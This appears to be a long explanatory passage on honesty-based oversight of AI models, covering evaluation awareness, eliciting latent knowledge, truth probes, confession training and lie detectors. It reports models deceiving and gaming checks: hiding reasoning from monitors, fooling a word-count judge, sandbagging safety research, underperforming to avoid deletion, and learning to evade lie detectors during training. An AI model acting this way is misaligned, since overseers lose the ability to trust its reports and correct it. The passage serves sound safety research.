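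How often a model remarks on being tested can also change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview commented on testing about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the increase came mostly from more refusals and a new way of wording them, with no large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

A model may write differently depending on who it thinks is reading. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to leave the content out, so the finding doesn't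 show how often they do this unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Spoken awareness can also overstate what a model believes. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. Counting written remarks would classify these runs as test-aware, even though the model's answers contradicted the remarks. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation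 is simulated.

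## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could score a method because they already knew the answer. The bank's investigator can likewise look up the notary's licence. But suppose the model's activations also distinguished from genuine contracts those forgeries that were too good for anyone at the bank to recognise. Nobody could then label examples to train a probe, or tell whether the model was right if it called such a contract forged.

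Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault guarding a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries it out. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the plan with the best predicted rating.

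A plan can get a high rating because it keeps the diamond safe, or because a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor can reliably predict the video in the tampering cases only if something in its computation reflects the tampering, but the people who rate the video see an ordinary diamond. More cameras would help, but the system would then search for plans that look good on all of them.

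Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor through a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can give reliable labels only in situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those situations and must generalise to the rest. At least two very different reporters would fit the labels. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

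| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens and steals the diamond | A photo with a visible edge | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

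Both reporters fit the first three rows perfectly, so training gives no reason to prefer either. Only the last row separates them, and if someone labelled it anyway, they would write "yes" and reward the human simulator. Other labelling mistakes also favour the human simulator. If 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 20 examples and the human simulator on none.

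### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test proposals with a game in which a builder suggests a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a situation where that training would produce a bad reporter. To keep the situations simple, they assume that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables and the probabilities that connect them.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer could check all 100 weaknesses and match every label. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

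AI assistants could extend human understanding to cover such attacks. The breaker replies that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything like science. A model that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain the folding to people. This matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the original system.

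People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, even if they would never have discovered it themselves. But this model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". People could then use it to predict the videos but not to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and much of their report concerns it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a more general limit on better labels. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value y that the model considers most probable given what it observes:

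P_model(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_model(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′

Rewarding a model for answers that an evaluator judges true may not make it honest, even if the model is capable and informed enough that its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A model that reports what the evaluator would believe then does as well in training as an honest one, so a training method with no preference among models that do equally well may produce it instead. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model will report what the evaluator would believe.

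The first result establishes only that something may happen, not how likely it is. In real training, gradient descent also finds some solutions more easily than others. The theorem shows that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty by itself, so any guarantee has to come from a bias toward one kind of solution. The theorem also assumes that people and the model use the same variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch.

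*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality, then asking it in use for the behaviour that fits an ideal evaluator. This method faces a similar difficulty. The model might extrapolate to the truth, or only as far as the best evaluator it met in training, and these two outcomes would also look the same during training.

### Penalties on the reporter

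If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, the developer could favor one by penalizing how the other computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues consider five such penalties.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It only has to locate a few concepts, while a simulator must contain a whole human model of the world | In a huge predictor, locating a concept may take more description than the human model does |
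| Computation time | It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | The training questions may need only easy human reasoning, and looking things up in a huge predictor is slow |
| Reading late stages of the predictor | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the video | It may work out what people will believe even earlier |
| Working with many predictors | A translation fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and output nonsense for any other |
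| Inconsistent answers across inputs | A simulator treats each case separately, so its answers may clash | A simulator may find answers that pass every consistency check people can apply |

In the counterexample about late stages, a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so" therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, which must wait for the thief's decision, and gets a smaller penalty.

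Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that direct translation is much faster than simulation on some set of training questions, and they say their argument against consistency checks is far from watertight.

### The worst-case standard

A proposal loses this game if there is any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it doesn't work. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the answer contradicts what the model represents. A solution has to work no matter what internal structure training produces.

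"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives two reasons for working on theory. The first is that a method that works on present systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another. The second is that rejecting ideas on paper is faster than testing each one. The paper reports that many machine-learning researchers were sceptical of this approach in conversation, because theoretical work gets little feedback from reality and its connection to actual risks is tenuous. Others expected that training on easy questions would work in practice, or that weaker AI systems would help solve the problem before it became urgent.

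Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, suggest a looser standard. A method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a bank clerk misses 10 of every 100 forgeries, a probe misses 20, and their errors are unrelated, only about 2 forgeries get past both. A human simulator fails even this standard, because a probe that has learned to predict the clerk's opinion misses the same 10 forgeries as the clerk.

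The looser standard suits the bank if forgers don't know about the probe. It suits the vault less well, because the system there searches for plans that get good ratings, and the search could find the few cases where the reporter is wrong.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so they looked for a direction in the activations that behaves this way. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the final word itself would not be the most obvious difference. A linear probe p turned each activation into a probability that the text was true, and training minimised

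L = (1/n) Σ_i { [p(x_i⁺) − (1 − p(x_i⁻))]² + min(p(x_i⁺), p(x_i⁻))² }

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also minimize this term, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. If the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes, the contract is forged" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 for both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

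The researchers tested the probe on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2% accurate, against 62.8% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Moving the threshold so that half of the models' answers fell on each side raised their accuracy to 67.2%, so about half of the probe's lead came from miscalibration in those answers. The method looked more promising when the researchers began the prompt with questions that had been given wrong answers. For UnifiedQA, the model most affected, the accuracy of the recalibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

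Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether the contract has an even number of pages, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term is zero because h − h = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. Page count therefore gets a perfect score. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe that classifies them that way and has the same loss.

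These proofs don't show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find it. The researchers tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' loss instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the review.

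In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice who thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They may only have detected whether the word given as her opinion matched the proposed answer. But when the prompt described her only as someone who always answers wrongly about companies, almost half of the probes trained with this loss predicted her wrong answers on texts about companies.

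This is the same problem as the human simulator. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude a person's beliefs, because those are also mostly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups, because doing so helps predict what people write.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has the model label a whole dataset so that the labels are logically consistent and each is predictable from the others. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nobody could have guessed that rule, so the failure mostly shows that the method finds concepts already prominent in the model.

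In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods like these on data closer to what an overseer would have. When the task was to judge whether public statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The second challenge used training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe. The third mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, on which a good method should show low confidence. No method worked reliably on any of the three challenges, including probes trained with labels on an easy task such as comparing the sizes of numbers. Combining those probes with unsupervised methods, or several unsupervised probes with each other, helped only partly. The bank would face at least the second challenge,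 because nearly all its contracts are genuine.

### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

Mallen and colleagues tested whether labels on easy questions are enough when the model answers falsely. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". The models trained on addition, for example, accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high.

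They trained linear probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. A probe that had learned what the model was about to say would be wrong for Bob, and one that had learned the correct answer would be right. They measured the result as

share recovered = (AUC − AUC_floor) / (AUC_ceiling − AUC_floor)

The floor, 0.53, is how well a probe trained to predict Bob's answers matches the truth on his hard questions. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions.

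| Probe | What it trained on | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" answers | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Burns and colleagues' loss | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Burns and colleagues' loss | All questions, including Bob's hard ones | 15% |

The best probe had an AUC of 0.79. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the gap. The unsupervised method did much worse with all the data, although its supposed advantage is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

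Results varied widely around the average. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap when judging the sentiment of reviews and 40% on science questions. Results also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. An investigator with only Alice's questions could not see this difference, so the researchers always used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer.

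They also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded the distribution of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case fell from it. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector may have reacted partly to the name, but it did worst on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests it also detected the change in how the models answered.

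As with planted secrets, it may be easier to recover the correct answers behind Bob's mistakes than behind natural ones, because the models had already learned those answers in pretraining and the researchers added the mistakes with small changes to the weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

### Where the theory stands

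In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case, and the three authors hoped for significant progress within a year. ARC has since moved to the broader goal of explaining mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the centre's returning executive director, describes a plan to explain a model's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and train against that prediction. An explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

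The plan depends on every pattern in a network's behaviour having an explanation, and on those explanations being practical to find. ARC's director considers the first very likely but puts the chance of the second below 50%. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people broadly enough to make ARC's work obsolete.

Progress so far has been on much simpler systems. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights. For typical random weights, this is more efficient than running the network on sampled inputs. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researchers don't yet fully understand how to find this structure and use it in an estimate, even in one non-trivial case.

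Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to the vault example, would check whether a good-looking result came about for the usual reason. The camera usually shows a diamond because a diamond is there, but tampering would produce the same picture in a different way. According to the same post, nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

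*Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. In the comments, the director adds that in the remaining cases those methods could work in principle but still fail because developers apply them badly, so applying them better might prevent more harm than projects like this one. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, wanted a less ambitious version that would test and improve the assumptions behind such explanations instead of seeking a universal theory.

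### Cases nobody can check

The quirky models are good evidence that a probe can track the correct answer when the model's output doesn't, but much weaker evidence that the probe isn't a human simulator. The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the probes, so on every test question the truth was also what a well-informed person would believe. A probe that had learned "a careful person would call this true" would have scored as well as one that had learned "this is true".

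A better test needs cases where the labellers were wrong and someone later learned the truth. Mallen and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark by Roger and others that comes closer to this. It trains probes only on cases where the available measurements match the real outcome, then tests them on cases where the two differ.

The bank could similarly train a probe only on forgeries that its clerks caught at once, then test it on forgeries that were discovered years later in court. A probe that had learned the clerks' opinions would miss the later forgeries, so catching them would show that the probe tracks more than what the clerks notice. But somebody eventually recognised those forgeries too, so a probe that tracks what a lawyer with years of evidence would believe could also pass the test.

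## What the limits mean for oversight that relies on honest answers

The bank can't wait for a court to decide whether each contract is forged, so in daily use it will mostly ask the model and act on the answer. This is honesty-based oversight, and for any fact it depends on four premises.

| Premise | How it can fail alone | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the fact | The model never compared the notary's two dates, so it honestly answers that the contract looks fine | A more capable model, written reasoning, or a search of the notary's records |
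| A question can bring the fact into reportable form | The activations distinguish this forgery from genuine contracts, but the difference doesn't reach the answer | Worked examples, another form of question, or a method that reads activations |
| The model then answers truthfully | The model could report the forgery, but its training discourages accusing customers | Honesty training |
| The overseer asks the right question | The bank asks only about the borrower's income | Open-ended questions and broader audits |

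Any of the four failures can leave the bank unaware of a forgery, and fixing one does little about the others. Suppose the model represents 80 of 100 forgeries, could report 60 of those if asked a suitable question, and would truthfully report 54 of those 60. If the bank asks about only half of its contracts, it learns of 27 forgeries. Making the model perfectly honest would raise this to 30, while asking about every contract would raise it to 54.

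The bank can sometimes work out which premise failed. Comparing a probe with the YES–NO margin, as in the logic task, can help show whether the model never represented the forgery or represented it without this affecting its answer. If the model calls its own summary misleading when told that another model wrote it, as the censored Qwen models did with their answers, it's more likely that the model wasn't being truthful.

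### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models more truthful by rewarding honesty separately. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only this confession, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

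OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

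Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess honestly to a judge that it can also fool. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a fake solution. Cheating earns more on the main answer. In the confession, the model could deny cheating, again with a 50% chance of fooling the judge, or it could show how it cheated. If q is the chance that the judge accepts a true confession, honesty pays when

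q > 0.5

They expect q to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and the judge has only one specific claim to check.

In one experiment, OpenAI used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

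The inequality also shows where the method could fail. If the bank's model approved a loan because the applicant was well known, the model might have no evidence of this to offer, and the judge might find a denial more convincing than an admission.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from honesty. The tests encouraged misbehaviour in the main answer but weren't designed to encourage lying in the confession. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions even before confession training, so the training may mostly have made the confessions more thorough. In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, training mainly made the model more likely to admit outright that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction, where before it had said it was unsure. Confessions to deliberate underperformance appeared to get worse, though most of those cases were borderline because the model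 admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a high score.

OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model answered without a written chain of thought. But a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the chain of thought at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal something nobody thought to ask about. The confession's list of instructions broadens what the overseer asks, but only to what the answer should have done.

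*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study that compared several methods for making models honest and detecting their lies, in five settings where models state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When the researchers asked models to classify their own statements as true or false, the AUC was 0.82–0.88. The researchers also tried to create a part of the reply that was always honest, much like a confession, but no attempt worked better than making the model more honest in general and then adding that format when questioning it.

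### What rewarding admissions can't teach

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether training a model to admit some lies would help it recognise others. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. For the factual lies, they asked a model a neutral question and then repeated it under pressure, for instance by having the model play a family's public relations representative. If the second answer contradicted the first, they had GPT-5 review it as a possible lie. The review changed about a quarter of all the labels, which shows how hard it is to separate lies from confusion.

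Training Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds, it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than without the training. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98–0.99 without this training.

That last result is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the model reported anything private. In one setting, the prompt tells a chess program that its developers will delete it if its rating exceeds 1,200, and the program picks the worse of two moves. Anyone who read the transcript could suspect the reason. Models also did better when the researchers asked whether "the assistant" had lied, which requires no introspection, than when they asked "Did you lie?"

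Cases where models misstate their own reasons are harder. Hopkins and colleagues put a star next to one option of a multiple-choice question, after examples in which the starred option was always correct. Some models then chose a wrong starred answer and justified it using the content of the question. The researchers suggest that the process producing the explanation may have no access to the star's influence. If so, the model is making up a reason without concealing the real one, and training it to answer "Yes, I lied" would teach it to report something it can't detect. They didn't test this mechanism, but even detectors trained on such cases missed some.

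Let c be the true cause of an answer, and s everything the model can draw on when it writes its report. However well it is trained, its accuracy at reporting the cause can't exceed

E over s of [max over c of P(c | s)]

Suppose the star caused half of the answers, and s is the same whether it did or not. The limit is then 50%. Rewarding admissions could make the model confess every time. This would catch every real case, but half of the confessions would be false. In the terms used earlier for margins, the reward would move the threshold without improving the AUC.

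Training can also change s. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen model learned to report alterations it had almost never mentioned, because the alterations left a trace in its activations that training could use. So training can extend what a model is able to report, but this kind of training requires correct labels. Researchers can label the starred questions by removing the star and checking whether the answer changes, but they can't do this for an influence they haven't thought of.

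OpenAI's confession judge works without such labels and rewards accounts that come with evidence. This may be enough to catch a broken word limit, which the judge can check in the text, but it offers less protection when a false account is as convincing as a true one. For example, a judge that read only Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1 would probably have accepted it.

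### Training what a model would say if interrupted

A fabricated explanation suggests that what a model says about its conduct can be quite separate from what it does, but an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the two can also be closely linked. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, as the J-space results suggest, then changing what it would say should change what it does. The paper tests this idea with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

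Researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks, stopped each one partway through, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers for training, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the task in its own words. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections, not on how to continue the task. They never interrupted the model in the tests.

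In the first test, the model had to write a short progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The second test gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn a bigger fee. Another model graded each reply from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive). The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" and repeated both tests. They chose words that had become more active after training.

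| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the faked bug, removing the directions left the original model's score unchanged and reversed most of the improvement. The second test is less clear, because removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive. With the directions removed, the trained model still scored 0.25 better than the original, compared with 0.33 with them in place, so only about a quarter of the improvement depended specifically on those directions.

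The first test is also fairly close to the training. A progress report, like a reflection, describes what the agent has done, and most of the gain came from cases where the model had hinted at the fake and now admitted it. The second test is better evidence that the training changed how the model acts, because the model more often refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it.

This kind of training could help a model that can recognise a deception but doesn't act on it. It wouldn't make the bank's model compare the notary's dates. The researchers also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so a reflection that works through the J-space might have little effect on it.

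### Probes as a check on answers

If the bank doubts an honest-sounding answer, it could run a probe for deception while the model writes. To train one, researchers typically record a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest or to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.96–0.999 for such probes on strategic deception that wasn't in the training data.

Even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Casademunt and colleagues set the threshold for their probes so that they would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Suppose the bank's model writes 100,000 replies, 100 of which are lies, and a probe with this threshold catches 90 of the lies. It would also flag 1% of the honest replies, or 999, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The bank couldn't treat an alarm as proof of a lie, but it could still use the probe to narrow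 its review to those 1,089 replies.

A larger worry is that a probe may stop working outside the setting where researchers trained it. *Rift* (2026) reports fairly encouraging results. Within a model family, probes trained on lies told in role-play detected lies in a bluffing game, and vice versa, with an average AUC of 0.873. They also transferred between languages, even after the researchers matched the lengths of honest and deceptive prompts. Transfer between model families was less robust. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports worse results. Each of the five linear probes it tested scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. On those datasets, an overseer would do worse by trusting the scores than by ignoring them.

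*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for some reversals. As with the quirky models, a probe trained only on cases where the model answers truthfully may learn to predict the model's answer instead of the truth, and it will be wrong once the model starts answering falsely. In the paper's experiments, probes trained only on truthful contexts had an AUC near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. Even a model trained with rewards to answer falsely still represented the truth. But to train the better probe, an overseer needs correctly labeled examples of the model lying.

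A collection of specialised probes may not solve the problem either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the best three for its type in only half of the cases. The paper suggests that the probes partly detect a general intent to deceive, and it leaves open whether they would work on agents that plan and use tools.

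The clearest test so far is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. The researchers made 13 trained liars from two Qwen models. These models described their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers, which is evidence that they knew the answers were false. A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths, so guessing scores 0.5.

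| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The written chain of thought | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations from a conversation that includes this question | 0.65 |
| Earlier deception probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions | 0.50 |

When the researchers merely told the original models to lie, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought scored 0.81–0.85. The judge had an advantage on the trained models because the researchers had selected them for admitting the truth in writing. The best of the other three combines asking with probing, so the model only has to process a question about the lie, not admit it. This probe still worked when the researchers prompted a model to hide what it had inferred about a user's gender, but it did much worse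 when they trained the model to hide it, so the training itself seems to have weakened the signal.

Asking can also produce false alarms. In the same study, an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely answered yes to 17–27% of questions about whether it had hidden goals or had been trained to conceal things.

### Training against the detector

A developer with a working lie detector might use it to penalise lies during training. The model can then raise its reward by being honest or by lying in ways the detector misses. Both earn the same reward, because it depends on the detector's reading, not on whether the reply is true.

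Suppose reviewers give a pleasing lie a reward of 1 and a plain truth 0.6, and a lie that the detector catches earns 0. If the detector catches a share t of lies, lying pays when

1 − t > 0.6

so a detector that catches half of the lies makes honesty the better choice. But t can fall during training. If the model finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 20% of the time, that lie earns 0.8 on average, and training will favour it. The detector would then report fewer lies even if the model told more.

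*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* tested training in which a lie detector helps label replies, using 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. With one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive replies more than 85% of the time. *Avoiding AI deception*, a summary of the study, reports that the deception rate under this method fell sharply, from 45% to as low as 7%, only when the detector caught more than three-quarters of lies. Another method, which learns from fixed pairs of replies, produced about half as much deception on average. The summary suggests this is because the model can't try new lies and see which go undetected. Stronger penalties for drifting from the original model also helped.

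Detectors can therefore still be used in training despite this risk. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector mainly to pick out suspicious replies, which more reliable and expensive reviewers then judged. Undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion.

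The same problem can affect any method that reads a model, including judges of its chain of thought and descriptions of its activations. One precaution is to keep a second method out of training and use it only for testing, but even that may not be enough. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which reinforcement learning lowered a probe's average AUC to 0.376 on new kinds of task, even though the training never used the probe. Overseers therefore need to retest their probes after each round of training, on cases where they know the truth.

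### How much questioning and cheap checks can cover

Some of this evidence suggests that questions and a few checks that need little compute are enough for most practical purposes. Asking a large model whether a transcript contained a lie worked better than using the trained detectors. The censored Qwen models also judged their own answers well, and for the smaller of the two, a linear probe did nearly as well as asking and took much less compute. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* concludes that coherent, strategic deception doesn't arise easily, because even models trained to lie could detect their lies when asked separately. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues also found that detectors worked better on more capable models, at least when a prompt had told the model to lie.

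The opposing view is that these successes come from the wrong cases. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer's behaviour would be extremely hard to tell apart from an honest model's. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that, without reliable ways to detect deception, developers can't trust evaluations to show how a model is disposed to behave. An evaluation can mislead, for example, when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. A reporter that predicts what people would believe, like the human simulator, could pass every check that people know how to make.

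A model can also mislead without saying anything false, and a lie detector has nothing to score when the model leaves something out. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Cooney and colleagues argue that how reliable a detector must be depends on what the overseer wants to claim. A moderately accurate detector can be useful as one of several tools in an audit, even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying. Certifying that an uncooperative model believes what it says would require far higher reliability, which they consider unachievable with current methods. The bank can use a moderately accurate detector if it can also check a sample of contracts against the notary's records and tolerate a few missed forgeries. A developer deciding whether to give a model control over its own security systems is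 closer to needing certification.

Better test scores may not settle the disagreement. To label a reply as a lie, researchers must show that the model believed otherwise, which they can do only if the belief appears somewhere they can read it. The tests therefore exclude lies that leave no such trace, so nobody can say how many of those the detectors would miss.
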